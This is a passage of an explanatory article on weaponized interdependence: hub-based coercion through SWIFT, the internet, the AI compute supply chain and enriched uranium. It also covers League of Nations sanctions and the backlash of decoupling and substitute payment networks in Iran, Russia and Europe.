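# Weaponized interdependence and the backlash it provokes in target states

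## How control of a hub in a global network becomes coercive power

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over a network's hubs to watch others, or to cut them off, for strategic ends. These networks carry money, data or goods across borders, and private firms built most of them for commercial reasons. The term comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The article opens with President Trump's decision in May 2018 to take the United States out of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action and reimpose American sanctions on Iran. Under that agreement, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Many of the reimposed sanctions applied to foreign firms, including firms with no presence in the United States.

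The American government could punish a European company for trading with Iran even if the trade involved no Americans and was legal in the company's own country. The company needed banks, and those banks needed the American financial system. Bruno Le Maire, France's finance minister, protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". According to Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 volume of responses to the article, the sanctions worked on the European allies, but Iran made no concessions. The theory is much better at explaining how a hub lets a state punish others than whether the punishment makes them comply.

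The hub state (called the hegemon in economic models) is the state with legal authority over a hub that others depend on. The target state is the state it threatens or cuts off.

### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node is an actor or a place, such as a bank or an internet exchange, and a tie is a connection that carries money, information or some other resource between two nodes. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. A hub is a node with a far higher degree than most.

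Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to have many hubs and to grow more even as latecomers filled the gaps. Drawing on network science and economics, Farrell and Newman argue that networks instead concentrate around a few hubs. One reason is preferential attachment, meaning that a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. In the simplest model, the likelihood is proportional to the node's existing ties, so a bank with a hundred connections attracts newcomers at a hundred times the rate of a bank with one, and early leads compound. Network effects also favor large hubs, because a service is worth more to each user when more people use it. Economies of scale do too, because a large operator can spread its fixed costs over more traffic.

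SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, is an example of all this. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank) was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about depending on that system, so in 1973 they founded SWIFT, which later served American sanctions. In 1977, the year of its first message, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to widen access, which brought in more banks. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it.

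Once such a hub exists, leaving it is hard even when a rival is better, because the rival is useless to the first bank that joins it. The rival has to persuade a large group to move together, but each member does best to wait for the others. The whole theory of weaponized interdependence depends on this lock-in.

### Watching and cutting off

A hub state can use its position in two ways. It can gather information from what flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could watch everybody else. It can also deny others use of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. Neither is new. Before the First World War, the British government drew up plans to disrupt enemy economies through the cables, shipping insurance and banks centred on Britain.

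A state needs two things to use a hub in either way. The first is legal or physical authority over the hub, and where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned may have to act together. The second is suitable domestic institutions, namely an agency that can give orders to the firms that run the hub and laws that permit those orders. The European Union, for instance, had SWIFT on its own territory but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office.

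Power over a hub differs from the economic power described in two older accounts. A state with a large market can threaten to close it, and a state that is another's only supplier of some good can threaten to stop selling. In both cases the target can look for other partners. A hub state can cut the target off from those partners too, because it can interfere with dealings between third parties. According to Drezner, a country has more ways out of a lopsided relationship with one partner than out of a system that all its partners use. The oil market has no single point of control, even if some importers depend heavily on oil, because many countries sell it and many buy it.

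### The test: financial messaging against the internet

Farrell and Newman test the argument on financial messaging and the internet, two networks that have hubs within American reach but differ in the institutions around them. If the theory is right, the United States and its allies should be able to use both the panopticon and chokepoint effects in financial messaging, as long as they agree, while the United States should be able to use only the panopticon effect on the internet.

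The financial case mostly fits the article's framework. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused, likening itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a duplicate set in Virginia. European governments complained when the programme came to light, then accepted it in exchange for a share of the findings. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU legally required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, an example of the chokepoint effect. But when the Europeans opposed a second disconnection in 2018, SWIFT dropped major Iranian institutions anyway under threat of American sanctions. The allies' agreement seems to have mattered less than the framework implies.

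The United States used its position at the centre of the internet mainly for surveillance and rarely to cut other countries off. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and a handful of American companies hold much of the world's data. Under the PRISM programme the government could compel those companies to hand over records on foreigners, and it copied traffic in bulk with the help of telecommunications firms such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us". But the government had committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control, and it had few legal tools for ordering technology companies to shut out another country.

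Farrell and Newman call their study a plausibility probe. They give two reasons why the United States did not use its position in the internet to cut others off: the government lacked the institutions to do so, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. Either reason would have been enough, so the case does not establish that missing institutions caused the restraint. The difference matters for prediction, because a government that lacks only the wish to cut others off can quickly change its mind. The cases also focus on how hubs are used and contain little on how targets respond. Drezner compares hub-based coercion with ordinary sanctions and concludes that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely but does not guarantee their success.

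### How long lock-in lasts, and what backlash means

The 2019 article limits its claim. States stay locked into a network only while they gain more than they lose by staying. Each use of the hub as a weapon adds to the losses, both for the target and for any state that thinks it may be next. Whether a state stays also depends on its outside option, meaning what it would have left if it refused the hub state's demands and lost access. A state with a poor outside option will tolerate a lot of coercion.

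Backlash is the general word for the decoupling, substitute networks or hostility that coercion, or the fear of it, provokes as that balance shifts.

- Decoupling is a lasting cut in a state's reliance on a hub it does not control. Farrell and Newman point to China, whose government reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to exclude the telecommunications firm ZTE from its supply chains.
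- A substitute network is an alternative system built so that its users can do without the original hub. Germany worked on wireless telegraphy in the early twentieth century because Britain held the submarine cables.
- Hostility is political: protest, retaliation, or a public that turns against the hub state.

The forms of backlash need not occur together. Le Maire's protest was hostile, yet French banks kept using dollars. SWIFT itself was a substitute network that grew out of commercial worry, without hostility between governments. A target's anger is therefore poor evidence that it is leaving the network, and vice versa.

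Farrell and Newman expected adversaries to erode the networks slowly and thought that faster change would come, if at all, from American allies. Western European states already control some important nodes, or could credibly build their own. Drezner was more doubtful that anyone would succeed soon, and judged Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar "fitful at best and feeble at worst". He also noted that many attempts at such coercion had failed because the targets expected them and prepared.

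### The compute supply chain

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A company such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design an AI chip. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits on silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory. Cloud companies install the finished chips by the thousand and rent out access to them.

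*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a working paper by a single economist, measures how concentrated supply is at each step using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The figures are for the 2025 market as of July 2026. The three fabricators are those named in Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check* as users of ASML's EUV machines for advanced chips.

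| Step | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML (Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Three: TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | no figure |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with about 90 percent | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 4,174 |
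| Chip-design software | Three firms, with 74 percent | 2,030 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States), with about 86 percent | no figure |
| Cloud services | Three American firms, with 63 percent | 1,410 |

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip output at 92 percent, though he cites a 2021 report, which is old for this industry.

To assess the potential for coercion, this index should be calculated by government rather than by firm. Cloud services look competitive by firm, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all subject to United States law, and treating their combined 63 percent share as one supplier's gives an index of at least 3,969. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of leading AI models, who score about 500 by firm and over 5,500 by country. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing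 power behind the most advanced AI, and that almost every other state gets its access through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces.

Further up the chain, no single state has authority over everything. ASML answers to Dutch law, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2019 to restrict its sales to China. Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would give allies 150 days to align their export rules with American ones. If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions, including on the maintenance of machines already in China. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the United States does not give the orders in Veldhoven, ASML's home town, and Germany, France and three other EU members backed him. China has its own hubs at the base of the chain. It produces about 99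 percent of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1 percent, so Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing access to the metal.

Chip-industry hubs such as ASML and Nvidia only partly resemble SWIFT. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, distinguishes chokepoints based on network effects, technological advantage, raw materials found in few places, or a dominant buyer. SWIFT belongs to the first group and ASML to the second. Thousands of banks would have to leave SWIFT together, whereas a single state could try to replace ASML without anyone's agreement, though it would have to learn to build a machine that is extraordinarily difficult to make. Nvidia combines some of the network effects with technological advantage, since engineers have spent years writing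 software for its chips and would have to rewrite much of it for another maker's.

The time it takes to replace a technological hub protects its power. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), chokepoint power depends on inventories, switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as on market share. Even ASML, the incumbent, expands slowly. CNews' *Главная микроэлектронная компания мира расписалась в беспомощности. Литографов на всех не хватит* (2026) reports that ASML will ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, has sold out its 2027 capacity, and does not expect to finish the first phase of a site it began in September until 2029. How quickly a cut-off hurts also varies along the supply chain. A cloud provider can close an account at once, but an embargo on new chips takes effect gradually, as the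 chips already in data centres wear out or become outdated.

An AI treaty, an agreement among states to limit or supervise AI development, could use both effects. Akimitsu, citing Sastry and colleagues (2024), notes that compute is easy to govern because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. Members could use the panopticon effect for verification by counting chips as they left the few packaging plants and requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. They could use the chokepoint effect for enforcement by withholding new chips, servicing or cloud access from a member that broke the rules or withdrew. Farrell and Newman's conditions would apply as they do to SWIFT. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would need laws that let them act on the treaty's behalf, and would have to agree each time on which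 members to penalize. Their limit would apply too, since a member that expected such a penalty would have a reason to start building its own chips as soon as it signed.

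## Two historical cases: League of Nations sanctions and American nuclear fuel

Backlash takes years to appear, because a state that wants to do without a hub must first build a replacement. Two twentieth-century cases are old enough for historians to have traced their full outcome. In the 1930s the members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, threatened to cut aggressors off from world trade. The League had no hub, so it depended on dozens of governments each stopping their own firms' trade. From the 1950s the United States supplied other countries' reactors with enriched uranium on condition that they did not use it for weapons. This case fits the theory of weaponized interdependence better, because one government owned the enrichment plants, and it is the closest precedent for a treaty enforced through control of compute.

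### The fear of League sanctions

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022), which began as a 2019 thesis, that peacetime sanctions grew out of the Allied blockade in the First World War. According to Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022), he estimates that hunger made worse by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany and at least as many in Ottoman Greater Syria. Officials on both sides came to believe, wrongly in Mulder's view, that the blockade had decided the war. The victors then wrote the technique into Article 16 of the League's Covenant, which required members to cut off trade and finance with any state that went to war in breach of its commitments. Its supporters meant it as a deterrent because they thought no government would risk the sudden ruin of its economy.

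The threat of sanctions worked against small states. Yugoslavia gave up a push into Albania in 1921, and Greece abandoned an invasion of Bulgaria in 1925. The League faced a larger power when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Its members stopped lending to Italy and buying Italian exports, but they kept selling it oil. The United States, then the largest oil producer, had never joined the League, and according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* the Senate refused to give President Roosevelt the power to impose an embargo. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on May 5, 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions a few weeks later.

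Mulder's thesis rests on how the large powers responded. Mussolini proclaimed a policy of autarky, or national self-sufficiency, in March 1936 while the sanctions were in force, and he kept to it after they ended. Germany was under no sanctions, yet in the same year Hitler launched a Four-Year Plan to make synthetic fuel and rubber and prepare the economy for war. Mulder attributes part of this to a "blockade-phobia" that memories of the First World War had created and the League's sanctions kept alive. A government that expected a blockade could make substitutes at home, or seize land that held grain and oil and plan for a war short enough to finish before shortages took hold. Conquest then made further sanctions more likely, which strengthened the case for more conquest. Henry Farrell, reviewing the book for Lawfare, inferred that the League's successes, actual and possible, helped to provoke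 German and Japanese expansion.

The main objection is that ideology and rearmament would have led these states to the same policies anyway, and the dates partly support this. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and Hitler began to rearm in 1933, both before the League had imposed sanctions on any large power. These governments wanted to overturn the postwar settlement, so their fear of sanctions came partly from their own plans for aggression. The Depression offers another explanation. Trade collapsed, Germany ran short of foreign currency to pay for imports, and many governments that nobody was threatening also restricted imports. *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance*, a review essay, treats sanctions as having reinforced a trend towards nationalism and rearmament.

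German nationalists had also wanted a self-sufficient bloc before the League existed. Friedrich Naumann proposed one for central Europe in 1915. Mulder, in *Author's Response*, accepts that there were many "varieties of autarky", but he points out that Naumann's plan and the Nazi one shared a desire for self-sufficiency that economic war had produced. This is a good reply to the claim that ideology alone was responsible, because it makes blockade one of the sources of the ideology. But if Germans feared blockade because they had lived through one, the war may have been enough to produce that desire, and Article 16 may have added little. Settling this would require a comparable country that was defeated in the same way and then left alone by its neighbours.

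The timing favours Mulder most clearly in Italy, where autarky became official policy under sanctions. Japan's case is less clear. The United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off its oil in the summer of 1941, and in December it went to war, partly to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, and the embargo was not the League's. Mulder writes that the threat of sanctions was an "unintentional stimulus to autarky" and "accelerated" the challenge to the interwar order. The evidence supports this limited claim. Fear of being cut off affected when and how these governments sought self-sufficiency, but did not create their ambitions.

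According to Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism*, the successes of sanctions all involved fairly weak regional powers: Yugoslavia, Greece and, in the late 1930s, a Spain exhausted by civil war. None could have replaced its foreign trade. They were also giving up less than the states that resisted, since it is easier to abandon a border war than a plan for an empire.

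### How enriched uranium became a hub

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a reactor's chain reaction going. Enrichment raises that share to the 2 to 4 percent that most power reactors need. Plants sell enrichment in separative work units, which measure the effort involved. According to *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), the American government was the non-communist world's only supplier of enrichment until shortly before 1986, and could set its prices and conditions freely.

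American officials recognized early that this position gave them influence. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, cites a 1957 National Security Council report in which officials expected American pre-eminence in civil nuclear technology to win acceptance for safeguards, the inspections and accounts used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A 1974 government study listed other countries' "dependence on external supply" among the sources of American influence. The Soviet Union also used fuel to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

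Sweden shows how the dependence formed. It began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for a bomb. Its first power reactors used heavy water bought from the United States, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors fuelled with enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States was keeping the price low to encourage that choice, because such reactors produce plutonium less suited to weapons and their fuel came with American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but by the time it decided, its electricity plans depended on American technology.

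The hub also had a panopticon effect, because intelligence agencies could watch regular purchases abroad and reactors are hard to hide. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 percent of the assessments where the country had a power reactor built or under construction, compared with 51.5 percent where it had none. They overestimated it in 48.1 percent of assessments with such a reactor and 15.2 percent without. Monitoring therefore made the agencies more suspicious rather than more accurate, which may have suited a policy of deterrence. Governments choose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may be skewed.

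### The order books close

Until the end of 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the three American enrichment plants, sold contracts to supply whatever a reactor turned out to need. It then switched to ten-year contracts for fixed quantities, which moved the risk to the customer. Utilities hurried to sign. According to a commission statement in the Ford Library, the commission had signed contracts for 107,000 megawatts of reactors as of one July, 26,000 of them foreign, and could promise to supply about 290,000 at most. In the summer of 1974 it reached its limit and stopped taking orders. Orders then totaled 323,000 megawatts, some of them conditional on regulators approving recycled plutonium as fuel.

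The shortage existed largely on paper. In the transcript *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), Victor Gilinsky of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, asked William Voigt, who ran uranium enrichment at the Department of Energy, whether it had been clear that customers could never take the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. Voigt agreed that it had. In 1975 the government let utilities postpone or cancel orders without charge, but it accepted no new ones until 1978 because the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted private companies to build the next plants. One consortium, led by Bechtel, planned a plant costing nearly $3 billion and was negotiating with Japan and others about taking a share, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*. Congress rejected the supporting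 bill, and the consortium never built its plant.

The closure affected customers much as coercion would have, although nobody in Washington meant it that way and the commission asked nothing of the customers it turned away. Brazil's contracts for two planned reactors became conditional, and in 1975 it agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, together with plants for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The United States objected, and Miller counts Brazil among five countries where the United States managed to block such sales or tighten the safeguards on them. The German enrichment technology never worked commercially. Brazilian engineers developed their own centrifuges outside international inspection, and the government announced them in 1987.

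### New conditions on old contracts

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 deliberately made American nuclear exports conditional on the customer accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. It also required the government to renegotiate existing agreements to give Washington a say over reprocessing and resale. Customers who had signed years earlier thus faced terms they had not agreed to. Soon after the Act passed, shipments to the agency that bought fuel for the European Community stopped for three to four months, until the Community agreed to discuss the new terms.

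By July 1979 the operators of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had ended American enrichment contracts worth about $1 billion. The German operators went to Urenco, a company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the Spanish one to Eurodif, a French-led consortium. They switched even though American enrichment, at about $89 per unit, was $20 to $30 cheaper. In a letter from the Department of Energy (1979), Voigt told the regulators that the operator of one of these reactors, Philippsburg-2, had no complaint about quality or delivery and was chiefly concerned about whether it could count on an export licence under the new Act.

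The department was trying to sell enrichment and asking for five-year export licences, so it had a motive to blame the licensing law. Gilinsky suggested that the Germans were trying to keep Urenco's order book full, and Voigt conceded that the German government had pressed the utilities to sign. The department's own letter also mentions four lost contracts for projects that the customers had cancelled or delayed, so those losses are weak evidence about American reliability. But Voigt had spoken to the utilities one by one, and one told him it was legally liable if it could not obtain its fuel. Government pressure and doubts about American supply probably both mattered, and the pressure had more effect on utilities that already had those doubts.

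In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched fuel for thirty years to two American-built reactors at India's Tarapur power station, near Mumbai, and India promised to use no other fuel in them. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. It accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused to open the rest of its nuclear programme, and it regarded the 1978 Act as a breach of contract. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to license two shipments. President Carter overruled it, partly because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made India's goodwill more valuable, and in September the Senate let the shipments go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

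The threat gained the United States little. India kept Tarapur under inspection and kept its other nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. Most of its later reactors ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, so the United States could not stop them by withholding enriched fuel.

### Which plants the supply shock caused

Urenco and Eurodif were both founded before the United States closed its order books in 1974, so neither can have been a response to the closure or to the 1978 Act. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in March 1970. France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973 and began production in 1979. Earlier signals may have contributed to Eurodif, because from 1971 the American government was saying publicly that private industry should provide new capacity, according to a paper in the Ford Library. France also had its own reasons,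 since it already enriched uranium for its bombs and did not want its reactors to depend on Washington.

The shock gave these plants customers. Utilities that could not sign with the Americans between 1974 and 1978 had to buy elsewhere, and after 1978 some chose to. A new enrichment plant needs long contracts before banks will finance it, and it has to compete for them with an incumbent that has already paid for its equipment. The American government removed that competition by refusing to sell.

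The projects that did follow the shock had a mixed record. Eurodif's partners launched a second plant, Coredif, in 1975, then shelved it as reactor orders fell. Brazil's purchases from West Germany came to little. South Africa announced its first enrichment plant in 1970, but built a larger one after the United States withheld fuel for the Koeberg power station. A plant built in response to a cut-off takes years to complete, and the market may have changed by then.

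The American share of the market fell anyway. The United States had been the sole supplier, but by 1975 it informally aimed to meet about half of foreign demand outside the communist countries, according to a memorandum in the Ford Library. By 1979 the Soviet exporter was delivering about 3 million separative work units to Western Europe. Voigt said it kept its price 5 percent below the American one. The last of the three American government plants closed in 2013. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* concludes that foreign competition was perhaps inevitable and that American policy hastened it, which fits the order of events.

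### The states that gave way

South Korea and Taiwan began nuclear weapons programmes and then, in the 1970s, nuclear energy programmes. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s under American pressure. Taiwan imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and expected nuclear plants to provide half its electricity. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present thought they had to accept the American demands because the United States controlled their nuclear fuel. South Korea was in a similar position after the 1973 oil crisis. Canada also threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless Seoul abandoned a planned reprocessing plant.

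Both governments also relied on the United States for defence, and Miller (2017) acknowledges that threats to withdraw protection and aid played a key role. He calls South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and Japan easy cases for his argument, since all four were friendly to Washington, and uses them to check whether the mechanism is plausible. Japan's nuclear industry wanted to protect its foreign trade and its plans for reprocessing, so nobody had to issue a threat. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb.

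Four of the nine countries that Miller counts as having pursued a bomb while running or building power reactors still acquired one: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. So did three of the eight that pursued one without reactors. France faced no sanctions, and it had chosen a reactor design that needed no foreign fuel. India and Pakistan faced sanctions that Washington later waived for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders thought the sanctions on them were also about apartheid and would continue even if they gave up the bomb.

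### Miller's study of sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that counting the countries that kept their weapons programmes under sanctions makes American pressure look less effective than it is, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Governments that depend heavily on the United States see what they would lose and do not begin a weapons programme. Those that go ahead have little to lose, so sanctions on them fail. This selection effect distorts sanctions data generally.

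Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law in the late 1970s, states that depended more on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. The sanctions actually imposed mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. He reports that nearly a dozen countries began a programme between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

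South Korea and Taiwan had already started their nuclear weapons programmes when the pressure came, which seems to contradict the pattern. Miller argues in his 2014 doctoral thesis that sanctions can stop an existing programme when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Both countries had started before the threat of sanctions became law.

In the same decade, however, most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force from 1970), exporting countries began to coordinate their controls, and Moscow kept its own allies in check. Comparing more and less dependent states helps rule out these explanations, because a change that affected every state equally would not produce a difference between them. But the states most dependent on America were also the ones it had promised to defend, and a protected state has less need of a bomb. There were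 also few weapons programmes, so reclassifying a few cases could affect the result. Reviewers in a roundtable published by the ISSF, a forum on international security, were largely persuaded, and Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on sanctions "convincing".

The more important limit for the question of hubs is that Miller's measure of dependence covers trade, aid and military protection, with uranium as one item among many. The study is good evidence that a dependent state will give up something it wants when the threat is credible and comes early, but it cannot show that control of fuel alone would have been enough.

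### Staying dependent or building a supply

Reliance on American protection does not explain who built enrichment plants. West Germany relied on American troops as much as South Korea did, yet it helped found Urenco. The difference was that Washington tolerated an inspected plant shared among three allies but worked hard to stop reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan. Those two could not make the equipment themselves, so the United States, as the hub state, could block the substitute as well as the fuel.

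Most of the states that built their own supply had a head start. The Urenco countries were already developing centrifuges, France had military enrichment, and India had reactors that burned natural uranium. Sharing the cost also helped, because each European consortium could count on demand from several countries' reactors. Centrifuges then made enrichment easier to take up. The older American plants had to be enormous to be economical, whereas a centrifuge plant can grow in small modules, and Miller (2017) cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build one.

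The benefits of complying also mattered. Taiwan and South Korea kept their fuel and American protection. South Africa expected to gain nothing, and India was asked to give up a weapons option it valued in exchange for fuel it thought it was already owed. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief after a bargain, an assurance South Africa's leaders lacked. The German utilities' problem was uncertainty, since they had no weapons programme to trade away and could do nothing to make an American licence more certain.

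The United States lost the market, but the rule it had used that market to enforce survived. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the American condition that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. By 2017, 11 of the 12 countries that made fuel for the most common type of reactor were members. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had built substitutes for American enrichment, but they had their own reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. France stopped supplying India's Tarapur plant when its contract ran out in 1993. India then bought fuel for the plant from China, which did not join the group until 2004.

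## Payment systems and reserves: what sanctioned and unsanctioned states did

A state that wants to stop depending on the dollar payment system needs thousands of foreign banks to move with it, so most responses to financial coercion stop well short of creating a new network. By contrast, a utility could stop buying American enriched uranium with one other supplier and a long contract.

Tan (2025), in *The Decoupling Dilemma*, sorts these responses by how far they reduce the target's dependence. Evasion conceals a single transaction to get it through, for example by using a front company. Adaptation is a standing workaround that still relies on the existing network. Governance decoupling means deliberately building separate rules, institutions and payment channels. Tan counts a change as governance decoupling only if it outlasts the sanctions that prompted it and spreads to states not under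 sanctions. This test helps separate lasting changes from emergency measures, but a change can also pass it for purely commercial reasons, so passing does not prove that sanctions were the cause.

### How the coercion escalated

SWIFT carries payment instructions, not the money itself. When a Turkish importer pays an Indonesian supplier in dollars, the two banks usually settle through accounts at large American banks, called correspondent accounts. The United States therefore has power over two hubs. It has to share its power over SWIFT with the European Union, but dollar clearing takes place on its own territory. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send instructions by a slower and less secure route, but without correspondent accounts it has almost no way to make a dollar payment.

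The US Treasury took the first step after September 11, when it began monitoring SWIFT records under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Farrell and Newman report that when Europeans challenged the programme on civil liberties grounds, the Obama administration sent its secretaries of state and the Treasury to defend it. No European government built a rival to SWIFT in response.

The first exclusion from SWIFT came in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. In February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT, and in March the EU banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's list. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented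 step".

Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority in the 2015 nuclear talks, and Iranian banks rejoined in 2016 under the agreement. That agreement is probably the best evidence that financial coercion works, although Iran was also losing oil sales to other sanctions, so the SWIFT ban's own contribution is unclear. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018, which gave later targets a reason to doubt any American promise of relief.

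After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks, and that summer Britain pressed the EU to consider expelling Russia from SWIFT. The EU did not do so, but the episode gave Russia a warning and more than seven years to prepare.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries and the EU froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and the EU barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU initially spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank, through which European companies paid for Russian gas. Europe's dependence on Russia thus limited how far it could use SWIFT as a weapon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*, the financial sanctions did not hinder Russia's ability to fight, because it needed neither its frozen reserves nor Western loans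 as long as it could sell its oil. That may understate the harm to Russia, but the war was still going on four years later.

### What Iran, Russia and Europe built

Iran mostly relied on evasion and adaptation. It bartered, traded through intermediaries in third countries and, according to RUSI's *Developing Bad Habits*, used financial centres with weak supervision. When the sanctions were lifted, its banks returned to SWIFT. By Tan's test, these measures never amounted to governance decoupling.

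After 2014, Russia built Mir, a national card network whose first cards appeared in 2015, and the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS, from its Russian initials), the central bank's equivalent of SWIFT. Both worked inside Russia. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, Russians could still use their existing cards in the country because a domestic processor already handled those payments, and Russian banks could message one another without SWIFT. The government could order domestic banks and shops to join, which solved the problem of getting them all to adopt the systems together.

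Russia could not require foreign banks to use its payment systems. Several Turkish banks accepted cards from Mir, the Russian card network, but stopped after the US Treasury warned in September 2022 that dealing with the network could lead to sanctions. By 2024 SPFS, Russia's alternative to the SWIFT messaging system, had several hundred members, most of them Russian. That June the EU banned European firms operating outside Russia from connecting to it. Washington and Brussels could punish firms outside Russia for joining a Russian substitute, much as the United States had stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear reprocessing plants.

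Russia's trade did move to other currencies. Realnoe Vremya's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года* cites Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, as saying that the dollar and the euro together had fallen to 15 percent of the country's international settlements by the end of 2025. Oreshkin has an interest in a low figure, but the share has almost certainly fallen, since sanctions prohibit many of those payments. The fall is therefore weak evidence of which currencies Russian firms would choose freely. Some of the new payment channels look like sanctions evasion. The European Central Bank's annual review, *The international role of the euro* (2026), describes A7A5, a digital token pegged to the rouble and launched in January 2025 to carry payments that sanctions had obstructed. Tan's test cannot yet be applied to Russia, because the sanctions have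 not ended.

Europe's attempt had better prospects, since its sponsors were rich and under no sanctions. Heiko Maas, Germany's foreign minister, called in August 2018 for payment channels that the United States could not control. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, so that companies could trade with Iran without sending money across its border. INSTEX would arrange for a European firm buying Iranian goods to pay another European firm that sold medicine to Iran. A partner body in Tehran would arrange the matching payment between the Iranian buyer and seller.

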